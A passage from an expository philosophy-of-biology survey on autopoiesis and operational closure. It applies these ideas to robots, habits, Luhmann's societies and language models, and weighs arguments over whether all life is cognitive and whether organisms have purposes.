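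Both robots received the same input, but tiny initial differences or a little noise soon made their internal activity diverge. In the robot that moved freely, the activity kept to a distinctive pattern, and the robot reached the light even with added noise. In the other robot, the activity wandered through nearly all the available states. The pattern therefore depended on the moment-by-moment match between what the robot did and what it sensed, not just on the input.

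The experiment clearly shows that steering needs a live feedback loop through the world, but not that the loop maintains itself. A control engineer would expect this result, since a thermostat given yesterday's temperature readings will also fail to control a room, even if the readings came from a thermostat of the same make.

Barandiaran finds self-maintenance in habits. Repeating an action strengthens the brain connections that produce it, which makes another repetition more likely. A habit can persist even when it harms the organism, as smoking does. In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran modelled habits with a robot whose controller stores the combinations of sensation and movement that the robot passes through. Each stored record pushes the robot to move as it did before. A record strengthens when the robot returns to that combination and otherwise fades, so only behaviour that leads to its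 own repetition survives.

A single habit does not make an agent. Barandiaran borrows William James's description of animals as bundles of habits and proposes that an agent exists once its behaviour serves mainly to conserve the bundle. For example, a person who puts on goggles that turn the world upside down immediately loses many habits of reaching and walking, and has to reorganise them to act coherently again. On this view, behaviour can go wrong by the agent's own standards, because some actions threaten its capacity to keep acting. A mind would die if disruption permanently destroyed that capacity.

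To illustrate such a bundle, Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues built another simulated robot, with three oscillators whose connections change as it acts. It alternates between approaching a blue light and a green one. They drew each recurring pattern of its internal activity as a point and each change between patterns as an arrow. The resulting network had dozens of patterns, with one group for each light and another for when the robot was undecided. A twin that received the recorded input produced different patterns, linked differently.

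Barandiaran treats this network as an example of operational closure, but its arrows show only which pattern follows which, not whether one enables another. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red and back to green also has a closed diagram, though its colours do not keep one another in existence. To test for closure in the stricter sense, an experimenter would have to prevent one of the robot's patterns and see whether the others disappeared.

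Real habits also last longer than the theory suggests. If practice alone sustained them, they would all fade without it. Some do, but people can ride a bicycle after a gap of twenty years, and smokers relapse long after their last cigarette. The brain's ordinary upkeep preserves the unused connections. Habits are therefore only partly precarious, some more than others.

### Societies

Sociologists took an interest in autopoiesis early. Maturana's *Cognition* (1978) comes from a conference held that April on autopoietic systems as a new foundation for the social sciences. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann made the fullest attempt to apply the idea to society in *Soziale Systeme* ("Social Systems", 1984), where he claimed that societies literally produce their own components.

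In Luhmann's theory, the components of a society are communications, not people. A communication combines some information, someone's act of uttering it and someone else's understanding of it. It is a brief event, so a society continues only if each communication leads to more, as when a question leads to an answer and the answer to an objection. Modern societies contain several such networks. In the economy, a payment gives its recipient the means to make another payment. In law, courts base rulings on statutes and earlier rulings, and later courts cite the new ones. A bribe may influence a judge, but only other legal communications can make the ruling lawful.

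The theory draws attention to a real limit on what lawmakers can control. Parliament can tax a product but cannot decide how the market will respond, and companies change their prices for reasons that concern payments. Maturana would call the tax a perturbation. But other theories of institutions also predict that companies will respond to a tax in ways lawmakers did not intend, so such cases are weak evidence that communications produce one another.

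Communications form a loop only if we count them by type. An answer can't enable the particular question that prompted it, because the question came first. But payments as a type enable more payments, much as the glider's processes recur as types although each update happens only once. Describing a network this way is legitimate, but the result depends heavily on how the sociologist divides communications into types.

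The more serious doubt is whether Luhmann was right to place people in society's environment, as something that communication needs but does not contain, much as a plant needs the sun. The sun does not depend on plants, whereas a speaking adult's thoughts depend on years of talk with others. If thoughts and communications enable each other, then by Di Paolo and Thompson's test people's thinking belongs inside the closed network. Luhmann could answer that a thought never enters a conversation as a thought, because the person has to put it into words. That is true, but sugar also has to be converted before it becomes part of a cell's membrane, and biologists still count the reactions that convert it as part of the cell.

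Varela thought the word "autopoiesis" was causing trouble. In the preface to the 1980 volume, the management theorist Stafford Beer had already suggested that many social institutions are autopoietic. In *Principles of Biological Autonomy*, Varela called proposals of this kind category mistakes. A firm or a family depends on agreements, expectations and conversations, and it is hard to say in what sense these produce one another or where their boundary lies. Varela used the term "autonomy" for what such systems might share with cells, which is that their own organisation determines how they change. He still held this view in 1997, when he treated operational closure as the general source of a living identity and autopoiesis as its cellular form.

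In conversations with Bernhard Poerksen, published in English in 2004 as *From Being to Doing*, Maturana complained that Luhmann had left human beings out. He argued that communications do not produce communications, because that takes people. He also thought that a truly autopoietic society would be a terrible place, because everything in it would serve to maintain the whole, as an animal's cells serve the animal, and what happened to any individual would no longer matter.

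The moral objection does not show that Luhmann was wrong, since an accurate description of a society may be unpleasant. But it rests on a factual difference that counts against comparing societies to organisms. People, unlike liver cells, can leave their societies, belong to several at once and try to change them. Luhmann would reply that this is why he made communications, not people, the components. That reply is consistent, but it again raises the question of what produces the communications.

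### Computers and language models

In *Enactive Autonomy in Computational Systems* (2018), Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst argued that a machine can have the kind of closure that Maturana found in the nervous system. Their example is a physical Turing machine, in which a head reads a symbol on a tape, follows a rule, writes a symbol and perhaps moves along the tape. What the head reads determines what it does, which in turn determines what it reads next. The machine's operation is functionally closed because its outputs return as its inputs.

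The smallest example of closure in a machine needs only one square of tape and two rules. If the head reads 0 it writes 1, and if it reads 1 it writes 0. The symbol then alternates forever, and the head reads only what it last wrote. Changing the symbol by hand perturbs the machine, but it continues to follow its own rules. A pocket calculator is different because the answer on its display affects the next keystroke only through its user.

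Villalobos and Dewhurst wanted to refute the assumption that computers are always under outside control, and on Maturana's definition of closure they succeed. But their example is also a problem for that definition, because if a head that switches one symbol back and forth has the same kind of closure as a brain, closure explains little about brains. Enactive theorists would answer that the machine is not precarious. If the switching stops, the head and tape stay as they were and can start again. Villalobos and Dewhurst suggested that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. Its parts would have to wear out, and its computing would have to help keep them working.

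A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. To write a reply, it produces one piece, adds it to the text so far and uses the longer text to produce the next. Because its outputs become inputs, it is functionally closed while it writes, in much the same way as the Turing machine. This closure does not settle whether anything in the loop maintains the model.

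In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Lola Almendros concluded that nothing does. They tested language models against three conditions for being an agent:

- **Individuality.** The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity. A language model's activity did not create it and, in ordinary use, does not even change it, because the numbers that store what it has learned stay fixed.
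- **Asymmetry.** The system must be a source of its interactions with the environment. Language models meet this condition only in part, since they mostly respond to requests.
- **Norms.** The system must have goals or standards that come from its own organisation. A language model's come from its developers and users.

Newer systems fit parts of this description less well. Rubin and colleagues list features that bring them closer to closure. A model can adapt to examples within a conversation, remember earlier conversations, use tools and respond to the results. In training, people's judgements of its answers can shape lasting tendencies in its behaviour. Rubin and colleagues still regard these features as an engineered approximation of closure, because the feedback loops carry information and change the system's state but do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible, such as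 the computers and the training procedure. They add that language models depend on outside sources of energy, but this is a poor reason for denying them closure, because every cell does too. The point about constraints is much stronger, because a cell has to keep working to maintain its enzymes and membrane, whereas a language model stays intact when it stops writing.

When developers train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it accordingly, its activity alters one of the constraints on its later activity. Subscriptions to the model may also help pay for its computers. One could therefore draw a closed network that includes the model, the company, its customers and its suppliers. In that network, the model would resemble a ribosome, which helps keep the cell going but which the 1974 paper did not count as self-producing.

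In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether its standard of success comes from the system itself.

| Type of system | How it evaluates its behaviour | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from labelled examples | It does not; its outputs only match or fail to match the labels | People who supply the labels |
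| Control system | By its present distance from a target | Designer who sets the target |
| Reinforcement learning | By the rewards that follow its actions over time | Designer who defines the reward |
| Learning driven by curiosity | By how much its own predictions or skills improve | Partly its own experience, but designers choose the measure |

Rafiee and Sutton class language models with systems that cannot evaluate their own outputs. This is too strong, since current models often check their drafts and correct mistakes, though they learned what counts as a mistake from training that others designed. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that no AI system yet has standards that arise from its own organisation. They also leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, which might look after its battery, its hardware or its learned skills.

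A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger maintains its battery's charge, but it does not replace the battery when it wears out. An agent that paid for its own computers, arranged their repair and restored its own software after a fault would have a much better claim to closure, even if people built the computers. The definition of operational closure does not rule this out, so the case against language models concerns how they work now, not what they are made of.

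### When the components come from elsewhere

The cases differ in how much their loops produce.

| System | What the loop renews | Where the parts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Its enzymes, membrane and other components | The cell's own chemistry |
| Immune network | Clones of B cells and their antibodies | New cells from the bone marrow, and division within clones |
| Nervous system | Patterns of neural activity | The growth and metabolism of the body |
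| Habits | Ways of acting and the connections behind them | The body and nervous system |
| Luhmann's societies | Communications | People who speak, write and understand |
| Language model | The text it is writing | Engineers, chip factories and training data |

The immune network most resembles the cell, because stimulation makes clones multiply and so produces more of the network's own components. Later experiments also damaged the immune network theory more than they did the others. This is partly to its credit, since an inherited disease can contradict a claim about which cells sustain which others. No comparable observation would force a follower of Luhmann to give up the view that communications produce communications.

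Vernon and colleagues require self-construction for organisational closure. A network that does not construct itself has no physical means of separating itself from its surroundings. A cell makes a membrane that a biologist can find. But if a loop runs from neurons through muscles and a cup and back to neurons, nothing in it marks where the system ends, so the theorist has to decide whether the cup is part of the system.

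A network that does not make its parts can also stop without being destroyed. Deep anaesthesia can suppress almost all electrical activity in the cerebral cortex for a time, yet patients wake with their memories and habits. If the cortical part of the mind were only a closed network of activity, it would have ceased to exist and a new one would have started afterwards. It persists because the neurons' metabolism maintains their physical structure throughout.

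## Arguments over whether every living system is cognitive

In *Biology of Cognition*, Maturana wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and that this holds for every organism, with or without a nervous system. His theory therefore implies that an oak and a yeast cell are cognitive. It also implies that a patient under deep anaesthesia, who perceives nothing and makes no decisions, is engaged in cognition the whole time, because the body is still producing itself.

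Everyone in this dispute accepts that organisms respond to their surroundings in ways that help keep them alive. Participants disagree about whether this is enough for cognition, what else cognition requires if it is not, and how much the answer depends on the chosen definition.

### Maturana's two arguments

In the 1970 essay, Maturana declined to define "cognition". He let its meaning emerge from his use of it and trusted the consistency of the whole theory to justify that use, so the reader has to piece the argument together. It goes roughly like this:

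1. A living system's organisation is circular, so its processes keep bringing it back to the same point in a cycle.
2. At each point it needs something from its surroundings before it can go on, such as a molecule of sugar.
3. Its organisation therefore implies a prediction that an interaction which took place once will take place again. If the prediction fails, the system disintegrates.
4. No two interactions are exactly alike, so the prediction covers a whole class of them. Any molecule of the right sugar will do.
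5. A system that depends on predictions about classes makes inferences, and its domain of interactions is a cognitive domain.

Steps 3 and 5 are the weak ones. The first two steps establish only that the cell needs a continuing supply of sugar. Calling this need a prediction suggests that the cell expects sugar, which nothing in the argument supports. A candle flame also needs a continuing supply of oxygen, accepts any molecule of it and goes out when there is none, so the same steps would show that the flame makes inferences about oxygen. A defender could answer that the flame does not make its own components as a cell does, but steps 2 to 5 require only a cycle that stops without a regular supply.

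In his 1978 paper *Cognition*, Maturana instead began by asking how an observer can tell that anyone knows anything. He answered that we look for effective action in some domain. For example, we say that people know French if they get by in French. He then set out to explain effective action, leaving aside questions about meaning, information and truth. What a living system does depends on its structure, and it can act only while it keeps producing itself. Maturana concluded that effective action is the continuation of self-production in a medium, so "to live is to cognite".

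Whether every living system is cognitive depends mostly on how cognition is defined. If cognition is effective action, and acting effectively means staying alive, then every living thing is cognitive and no observation of a bacterium could count against the claim. If we judge effectiveness in some other domain, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a perfectly healthy student can fail a French exam. Effective action is also only our evidence that someone knows French, since a person who is completely paralysed may know it just as well.

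Maturana expected an objection about mistakes and answered it with two examples. In the first, a dog plays with a slipper, and an onlooker says the dog doesn't know what slippers are for. In the second, a teacher asks a student to find the height of a tower with an altimeter. The student uses the instrument's length to work out the height by geometry, and the teacher fails the student for not knowing physics. According to Maturana, the dog properly handled a toy, the student properly handled a geometry problem, and the mistakes exist only for the onlooker and the teacher.

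This is fair to the student, who did find the height. But if the student had multiplied 12 by 15 and written 170, that would be a mistake by the student's own standard, and the student would correct it on checking the calculation. Maturana could reply that a student who checks a calculation is acting as an observer of their own work, which his theory allows. A bacterium can't do this, so its cognition is never mistaken, and it can fail only by dying. Many people would say that a state that can't be wrong isn't knowledge, which is probably the main reason the thesis sounds so odd.

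These objections do not undermine the technical idea of a cognitive domain, because it is useful whatever we call it. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* sets out the complete domain of a pattern that hardly anyone would say knows anything.

### A vesicle, a bacterium and a person

In 2004 two pairs of researchers who were sympathetic to autopoiesis argued that it can occur without cognition.

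*The embodied transcendental* describes a mathematical model of a simple cell that Paul Bourgine and John Stewart used. A substance A passes through the cell's membrane, whose components, C, catalyse a reaction that joins two units of A into one of B. From time to time a C decays into D and drops away, leaving a hole. When a B touches the edge of a hole, it turns into a C and fills the gap. The cell collapses if its holes become too numerous or too large. Bourgine and Stewart counted the cell as autopoietic because it makes its own boundary, and that boundary contains the reactions that produce it.

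They did not think this made the model cell cognitive. Under their definition, which Bourgine (2010) repeats, a system is cognitive if and only if its "sensory inputs" trigger specific actions that keep it within a viability constraint. In the model, B drifts in the same way whether or not there is a hole, and no signal from outside changes what the cell does. But the edge of a hole arguably triggers the repair, which keeps the cell viable. The definition therefore excludes the cell only if "sensory" implies something like a response to an outside signal, so it needs a fuller account of sensing.

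Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi stayed closer to Maturana. They agreed that cognition is an interaction through which an organism and its environment define each other. For a cell, they took the most direct form of this interaction to be metabolism, in which the cell takes in material from outside and converts it into its own substance. They called this "assimilation", borrowing Piaget's term, and used his term "accommodation" for a second level, at which a cell changes its metabolism to deal with an unfamiliar molecule. Luisi's vesicles take up a precursor and turn it into membrane, but they have no metabolism for the material to enter. Bitbol and Luisi therefore judged them autopoietic but not cognitive, and concluded that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient.

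Enactive authors add adaptivity to autopoiesis. Huffermann (2025), in *Living Is a Teleologically-Constituted Mode of Being*, illustrates the difference this makes with a burning candle. A flame under a glass uses up the oxygen and goes out, but if the candle tried to escape from the glass, we would think it was alive.

| Author | What cognition requires | Vesicle of 2001 | Swimming bacterium | Person |
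|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturana | Effective action, which for a living system is continued self-production | Yes, if it is autopoietic | Yes | Yes |
| Bourgine and Stewart | Sensing that triggers action to meet a viability constraint | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bitbol and Luisi | A metabolism that assimilates material from outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enactive authors | Adaptivity in a system that maintains itself | No | Yes | Yes |

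The disagreement with Maturana about the vesicle is almost entirely about definitions. Both sides could observe the same vesicle, agree on every reaction in it and still classify it differently. An experiment could change how they classify it only by changing the vesicle, for instance by giving it a pore that opened when it was running low on membrane material.

The three narrower definitions agree on all three cases but differ on others. When *E. coli* runs out of glucose and has only milk sugar left, it stops growing until it has made the enzymes it needs. For Bitbol and Luisi this is a good example of cognition at the second level. But van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, identify cognition with sensorimotor coordination. They find it in *E. coli* because its signalling system works somewhat like a nervous system and steers its swimming. On that view, a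 change of enzymes looks like ordinary metabolism. A bacterial species that can't move but readily switches foods would then be cognitive on the first account but not the second.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger raises the opposite problem. It senses and acts, so it satisfies Bourgine and Stewart's definition if a minimum battery charge counts as a viability constraint. It does not meet the criteria of Bitbol and Luisi or of most enactive authors, because it has no metabolism and does not produce itself. Bourgine accepts that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic. The definition leaves open who may set the constraint. If a designer may set it, a thermostat is cognitive, because it senses the temperature and acts to keep a room within limits. If the constraint has to concern the system's own existence, the vacuum cleaner hardly qualifies, since a flat battery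 doesn't destroy it.

Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines*, raise a separate problem for adaptivity by asking how a simple organism could evaluate its own condition. If it does so through changes in its structure, and those changes must themselves be responses to what is good or bad for it, then something has to evaluate that first, which takes further changes, and so on without end. If blind mechanisms are enough, they ask whether there is still a mind.

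The regress is avoidable. In the catalyst cell with emergency channels, the channels open when the catalyst falls below a certain level, and no further process has to judge that level to be bad. But "evaluation" then means only that the cell has a mechanism that responds to danger in a way that tends to remove it. Enactive authors usually want evaluation to involve purpose and meaning as well. As a definition of minimal cognition, though, the weaker version is clear, and experimenters can test for it.

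### Stretching the word

Outside the autopoietic tradition, the most common complaint is that all these definitions stretch the word "cognition" to cover things that nobody used to call cognitive. Huffermann says that people who would rather call a bacterium's behaviour "proto-cognitive" differ from him mostly in vocabulary. He prefers "basal cognition" for the flexible, goal-directed sensing and responding of simple organisms. To show that such responses differ from purely physical reactions, he quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith on roots and salt. Both change when they meet water, but the salt just dissolves, whereas the plant has a pathway of genes and hormones that makes its roots grow in a direction that suits its needs.

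Huffermann also has a more substantial reply, that any biological account of cognition will have to include what sense-making describes, whatever we call it. This seems right, but it doesn't show that all living systems are cognitive. Something can be a necessary part of explaining cognition without being cognition itself, just as any account of how people run marathons has to include breathing, even though breathing isn't running.

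Broadening the term "cognition" also threatens its tie to life, because the term may then cover things that are not alive. Active materials use energy from their surroundings to move or organise themselves, as some oil droplets do when they travel along a chemical gradient. *Active materials* (2020) considers whether these nonliving materials are instances of minimal cognition. On this account, they can serve as minimal models of cognition only if they share its basic features and general patterns of behaviour. The resulting concept is very inclusive, since it picks out the most essential requirements and sets no threshold. Accepting that such materials are cognitive means giving up the claim that only living things are. Anyone who rejects this but still counts bacteria as cognitive needs a reason for drawing the line there, other than that bacteria are alive.

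Another argument appeals to continuity. Because minds evolved from simpler forms of life by small steps, enactive authors often infer that something of the mind must already be present in the simplest organisms. But small steps can lead to something that was not there at the start. A toddler is not an adult, even though no particular day marks the change from one to the other. Most enactive authors would accept this, and Huffermann says explicitly that he does not want to reduce mind to life. Their claim is then that the same principles operate throughout, which is more modest than Maturana's equation of living with knowing and much easier to check against particular cases.

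### Memory, mistakes and absent things

The hardest cases come from human thought. Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), who defend the enactive approach, set out the problem in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*. People remember the house they grew up in, imagine holidays they may never take and think about all the things that belong to the Pope, which have nothing visible in common. None of these things need be near the thinker. The usual explanation is that representations in the brain stand in for them. These representations can also be wrong, as when someone remembers blue walls in a room that was green.

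A bacterium's memory is much more limited. When an attractant binds to one of *E. coli*'s receptors, the signal to the flagella changes almost at once. Enzymes then add chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptor, which slowly cancels the change, so the number of tags reflects conditions a few seconds earlier. Calling this memory does not explain how a person remembers a house. The objection therefore suggests that the claim that bacteria are cognitive, even if it is true, explains very little about the cases that made people interested in cognition.

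In Maturana's account, a single cell responds to physical events, such as the arrival of a molecule or a photon. In an animal, light changes the receptors in the eye one by one, but the nervous system responds to relations among the active receptors, which is how a cat can react to a bird. Some nervous systems can also interact with their own states as if these were separate objects. Maturana called this "abstract thinking" when humans do it. His proposal allows for thoughts about absent things, but it doesn't explain why a brain state is about one house and not another.

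Maturana compared organisms to a pilot who lands in zero visibility by keeping the dials within their limits. When friends praise the landing, the pilot answers, "What flight? What landing?" Maturana meant that only an onlooker sees an organism deal with a world. But the pilot lands safely because the altimeter's reading varies with the aircraft's height. If someone disconnected the altimeter, the same skill with the dials would end in a crash. The altimeter is a representation in Kiverstein and Rietveld's sense, because it stands in for ground that the pilot cannot see, and it can be wrong.

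Kiverstein and Rietveld reject the option of limiting enactive theory to direct dealings with the surroundings and leaving memory and planning to others. This would need a sharp line between lower and higher cognition, which they think nobody can draw. They argue that our ancestors did not need internal representations at any point in the history of human minds. In their view, higher cognition is distinctive because it extends over longer periods. They explain this using affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer, as a chair offers a place to sit. Social practices make the human environment very rich in affordances, and skilled people coordinate with it in long activities that contain shorter ones.

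This works quite well for planning a holiday. The planner looks at a calendar, asks a friend, books a room and writes a list, and each step leaves something present to guide the next. It works less well for someone who lies in the dark and counts the windows of a childhood home, because there is no calendar or list to respond to. If the answer depends on a lasting change that the house left in the brain, and a different house would have left a different change, then that change guides the count when the house is absent and can make it wrong. By Kiverstein and Rietveld's own definition, the change looks very much like a representation. They could reply that it has its effect only as part of a practised skill and does not stand in for anything, and they acknowledge that they have not addressed every aspect of the problem.

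Unlike the dispute about vesicles, this one can partly be tested by experiment. In 2013 the neuroscientists Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from the hippocampus of rats that were about to run to a place where they had found food. Certain cells there normally fire when the rat is at a particular spot. Before the rat set off, these cells fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its current position to the remembered place, and the sequence helped to predict the route it took. An enactive theorist may still avoid the word "representation", but must then explain in some other way why the activity matches a path the rat has not yet run. The result counts against the view that animals never need internal stand-ins, but it concerns only rats and short journeys, so it leaves open whether much of human thought needs them.

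### Is cognition a natural kind?

Mario Villalobos thinks that the followers of Maturana and the enactive authors often don't disagree. He and Palacios argued in 2021 that the two groups have different ideas of what sort of category cognition is. On their reading, enactive authors treat cognitive systems as a natural kind, like gold, because an atom with 79 protons is gold whatever anyone thinks of it. Followers of Maturana treat them more like weeds. An observer decides which performances count as effective, much as gardeners decide which plants are unwanted. The two groups therefore make different claims when they say that a plant is cognitive. Villalobos and Palacios call the positions incommensurable, meaning that no common standard exists by which to compare them.

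The reading fits the 1978 paper, in which observers ascribe cognition based on behaviour they see as successful. It fits the 1970 essay less well, because there the organism's own organisation defines the domain in which it acts to maintain itself. In *The Concept of Mind and Cognition in the Autopoietic Theory*, Villalobos (2022) goes further. He rejects Fritjof Capra's interpretation of Maturana and denies that the theory establishes any intrinsic, necessary link between life and cognition. This is a defensible way to develop the theory, but it is hard to reconcile with Maturana's unqualified statement that living systems are cognitive systems.

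Treating cognition as a convention also creates a problem, because ascribing cognition is itself a cognitive act. If cognition exists only where someone ascribes it, the person ascribing it seems to need someone else to ascribe cognition to them. Villalobos and Palacios recognise this problem and leave it for other work.

The two sides disagree about whether cognition is a natural kind, and evidence can bear on that, so "incommensurable" is probably too strong. Members of a natural kind share properties beyond the ones used to pick them out, which is why a chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of gold can predict that of the next. A biologist could check whether cells that pass a test for adaptivity are also more likely than cells that fail it to ignore a harmless stimulus after many repetitions, or to weigh a food against a poison when the two come together. If such abilities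 go together across unrelated species, the category is a useful discovery, but if they turn up in every possible combination, those who call cognition a convention have the better case.

### Fungi

Fungi are a good test because they have no nerves and no centre, and most of them don't swim. The body of a typical fungus is a mycelium, a network of fine threads called hyphae that grow through soil or wood. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, argues that these networks are minimally cognitive because they meet four criteria:

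- They use feedback to regulate their behaviour.
- They keep internal conditions within the limits they need to survive.
- Past interactions with their surroundings alter what they do now.
- They can change over several timescales in ways that prepare them for the future.

On Šekrst's account, memory is a lasting change that adjusts later behaviour in ways that help the organism stay viable, rather than a store of content. A branch bent by the wind keeps a trace of the wind, but Šekrst does not count this as memory because the trace plays no part in regulating the tree's survival.

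The most striking evidence comes from a 2020 experiment by Fukasawa, Savoury and Boddy. They let the wood-decaying fungus *Phanerochaete velutina* grow from one block of wood across soil to a new piece, then moved the original block to fresh soil. More hyphae grew out of the side that had faced the new wood, even though the new wood was no longer there. In another study, of 19 species of soil fungi, eight grew better at 40 °C if they had first been warmed to 35 °C. In some fast-growing species, this benefit halved in about five or six hours. Genetically identical spores of the mould *Aspergillus fumigatus* also behave differently depending on the conditions in which the parent produced them.

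Šekrst knows of nobody who has repeated the wood-block experiment, and acknowledges that the side that had faced the new wood may simply have held more fragments able to regrow. Šekrst also acknowledges that some biologists regard the heat results as ordinary acclimation. Šekrst replies that acclimation and memory may lie on a continuum, and that the third and fourth criteria are enough to tell a merely reactive process from one that relies on memory.

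The fungal results don't seem to be enough. If the heat results count as memory, it is hard to see why a suntan doesn't, since it is a lasting change caused by past sunlight that alters how the skin responds to later sunlight and protects the body in the future. The directional regrowth also comes from one fungus, the heat results from others and the spore results from moulds, so the evidence does not yet show that any single fungus meets all four criteria.

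An experimenter could test whether extra fragments explain the regrowth, for example by trimming both sides of the block until they held equal amounts of fungus. But the result would not change Šekrst's verdict, because on that account an uneven distribution of fragments is a form of memory if it biases growth towards past food. It also would not change the mind of a sceptic who thinks memory must be more than this.

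Other experiments could change both positions. One is to put fresh wood on different sides of the relocated block and measure whether the old bias helps the fungus find food sooner, since Šekrst's definition requires the trace to be useful. A harder test would be to offer food repeatedly on the side away from the old source and measure whether the fungus stopped favouring the old direction more quickly each time. Leftover fragments could explain a single lopsided regrowth, but they would not by themselves explain why the fungus adjusted faster with each trial.

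## Arguments over purpose, meaning and feeling

Even if a fungus found food faster with practice, it might not grow in order to find food, and finding it might not matter to the fungus. Maturana and Varela originally denied that organisms have purposes, but nearly thirty years later Varela had changed his mind. In a paper published the year after his death, he and Andreas Weber argued that any system that produces itself has a real purpose, and that its surroundings have meaning for it.

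Goals, norms, meaning and feeling are easy to confuse in this debate, and the example of a bacterium swimming towards sugar can help to separate them. The bacterium has a goal if its swimming aims at reaching the sugar. It is subject to a norm if it can do well or badly by some standard. The sugar has meaning for the bacterium if it counts as food for the bacterium itself and not only in a biologist's description. The bacterium has feeling if there is something it is like to be that bacterium, for example if it experiences hunger. Having one of these does not obviously imply having the others, since a guided missile aims at its target but nobody supposes that it feels anything.

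### Kant, Jonas and self-affirmation

In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) start from Immanuel Kant's account of organisms in the *Critique of Judgement*. Kant refused to say that a river exists for the sake of the people who sail on it, but he thought that an organism's purpose seems to lie within the organism itself. A tree, for example, grows the leaves that feed it. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose, meaning that it is both cause and effect of itself, and that each part exists through the others and for their sake. Weber and Varela point out that this closely anticipates the definition of autopoiesis.

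Kant thought that human beings cannot help judging organisms as having purposes, because of how our understanding works, but that we cannot know whether they really have them. He also denied that a Newton would ever explain a blade of grass by mechanical laws alone. Many biologists since have treated purpose as a convenient way of talking, which an explanation by natural selection can replace.

Weber and Varela argued that the purposes are real, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas's account of metabolism. A stone remains the same stone by keeping its matter, whereas an organism has to keep replacing its matter or die. Jonas saw freedom in the fact that an organism's form does not depend on any particular atoms, and necessity in its constant need for new ones. Because an organism has to keep itself in existence and can fail, Jonas held that it is concerned with its own survival, or in his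 phrase, that life "says 'Yes!' to itself".

Jonas's second argument was from experience. We are living bodies ourselves, and we know from the inside what it is to want to go on living. He thought we can recognise the same struggle in a bacterium when we see it swim away from a harmful chemical.

In Weber and Varela's view, Jonas lacked only a scientific theory of self-production, which autopoiesis supplied. Their combined argument has six steps:

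1. A cell produces itself as an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
2. It exists only while this activity continues, and the activity can fail.
3. Self-production is therefore "already and inevitably a self-affirmation", so the cell has the purpose of maintaining its identity. This is a goal.
4. Some events help the cell to maintain itself and others hinder it, so they are good or bad for the cell. This is a norm.
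5. The cell's physical surroundings become a world in which things have significance. Sugar is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. This is meaning.
6. The cell is a subject with its own perspective, "a locus of sensation and agency". This at least suggests feeling.

The first two steps are facts about cells. The third jumps from "the system maintains itself" to "the system aims to maintain itself", mostly through the word "affirmation". The fifth makes another jump, because something can be good for a thing without mattering to it, as oil is good for an engine. Weber and Varela would answer that people set the standard for the engine, whereas the cell sets its own. But a cell could set its own standard without being affected by how well it met that standard. Di Paolo added adaptivity to the theory to close this gap.

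Enactive authors nevertheless adopted the conclusion. In *Living Ways of Sense Making*, Thompson (2011) describes all living beings as "sense-making beings" that bring forth significance by interacting with their environment.

### The objection that a circle has no direction

Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward objected that this restores what Maturana had removed. As they point out in *Living Systems* (2015), we do not say that lightning chooses its path to the ground. On Maturana's theory, organisms do not choose what to do either. They have no goals, and nothing is good or bad for them. They are structurally determined, but so are machines. Thompson had used a cash machine as an example of something people control from outside, but Maturana thought that someone who presses a tape recorder's button only triggers the recorder.

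Villalobos and Ward's main argument is that the closed loop of sensing and moving gives no reason to say that a bacterium is directed at its world, though enactive authors take it as one. The loop runs through the bacterium and the water, and nothing in it makes the water the part that the rest is aimed at. We see the bacterium as directed outwards because we, like the water, are outside it, just as whether a moving car is approaching or receding depends on where the onlooker stands.

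Villalobos and Ward argue that selectivity alone does not give a system direction. A bacterium responds to sugar and ignores most other molecules, but a candle flame likewise depends on oxygen and makes no use of argon, and nobody thinks that the flame values oxygen. Hot water in a mug is also selective, since it takes up material from the tea leaves but not from the bag. Villalobos and Ward allow that closure and selectivity might be enough together, but then enactive authors have to explain why the two produce purpose in combination when neither does separately.

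This argument works well against deriving purpose from sensing and moving. It is weaker against Weber and Varela, who began with metabolism. The two sides of the production loop can be told apart, because the cell makes its enzymes and membrane but not the sugar. This shows what would cease to exist if the loop stopped, but not that the cell aims to prevent that. Adaptivity might supply that aim, but then the purpose comes from how organisms regulate themselves and not, as Weber and Varela claimed, from self-production alone.

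Villalobos and Ward do not claim to have shown that organisms lack purposes, and they allow that the enactive view might be justified on other grounds. One candidate is Jonas's appeal to experience, which they rejected in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016) as a problematic anthropomorphism that could put the enactive approach at odds with cognitive science.

Other philosophers answered differently. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous and that Villalobos and Ward are open to the same charge. *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* replies that enactive authors do try to justify their claims about purpose scientifically, and that if anything they pay too little attention to human experience. *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* accepts the label and defends a modern anthropomorphism as compatible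 with today's life sciences.

Even if some anthropomorphism is harmless, these replies leave a weakness in Jonas's argument from experience. People know from the inside that they want to live, but what they share with bacteria is metabolism, and almost none of a person's metabolism comes with any feeling of striving. The liver, for example, works without the person noticing any wish.

### Norms that only forbid

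Barrett argues in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* that even if self-maintenance does give organisms a norm, it would be a very limited one. If the basic value is to persist, the norm rules out leaving the viability region but does not rank the states inside it. Barrett calls such norms proscriptive because they only forbid things.

An organism sometimes reorganises itself in response to a threat and ends up better equipped than before. Oddly, on a proscriptive account this improvement is just luck, since the organism was aiming only to recover. Barrett also doubts that a norm of persistence could be extended to explain enjoyment or creativity. Enactivists could add positive norms that tell an organism what to become, but these seem to conflict with the principle that an autonomous system sets its own standards.

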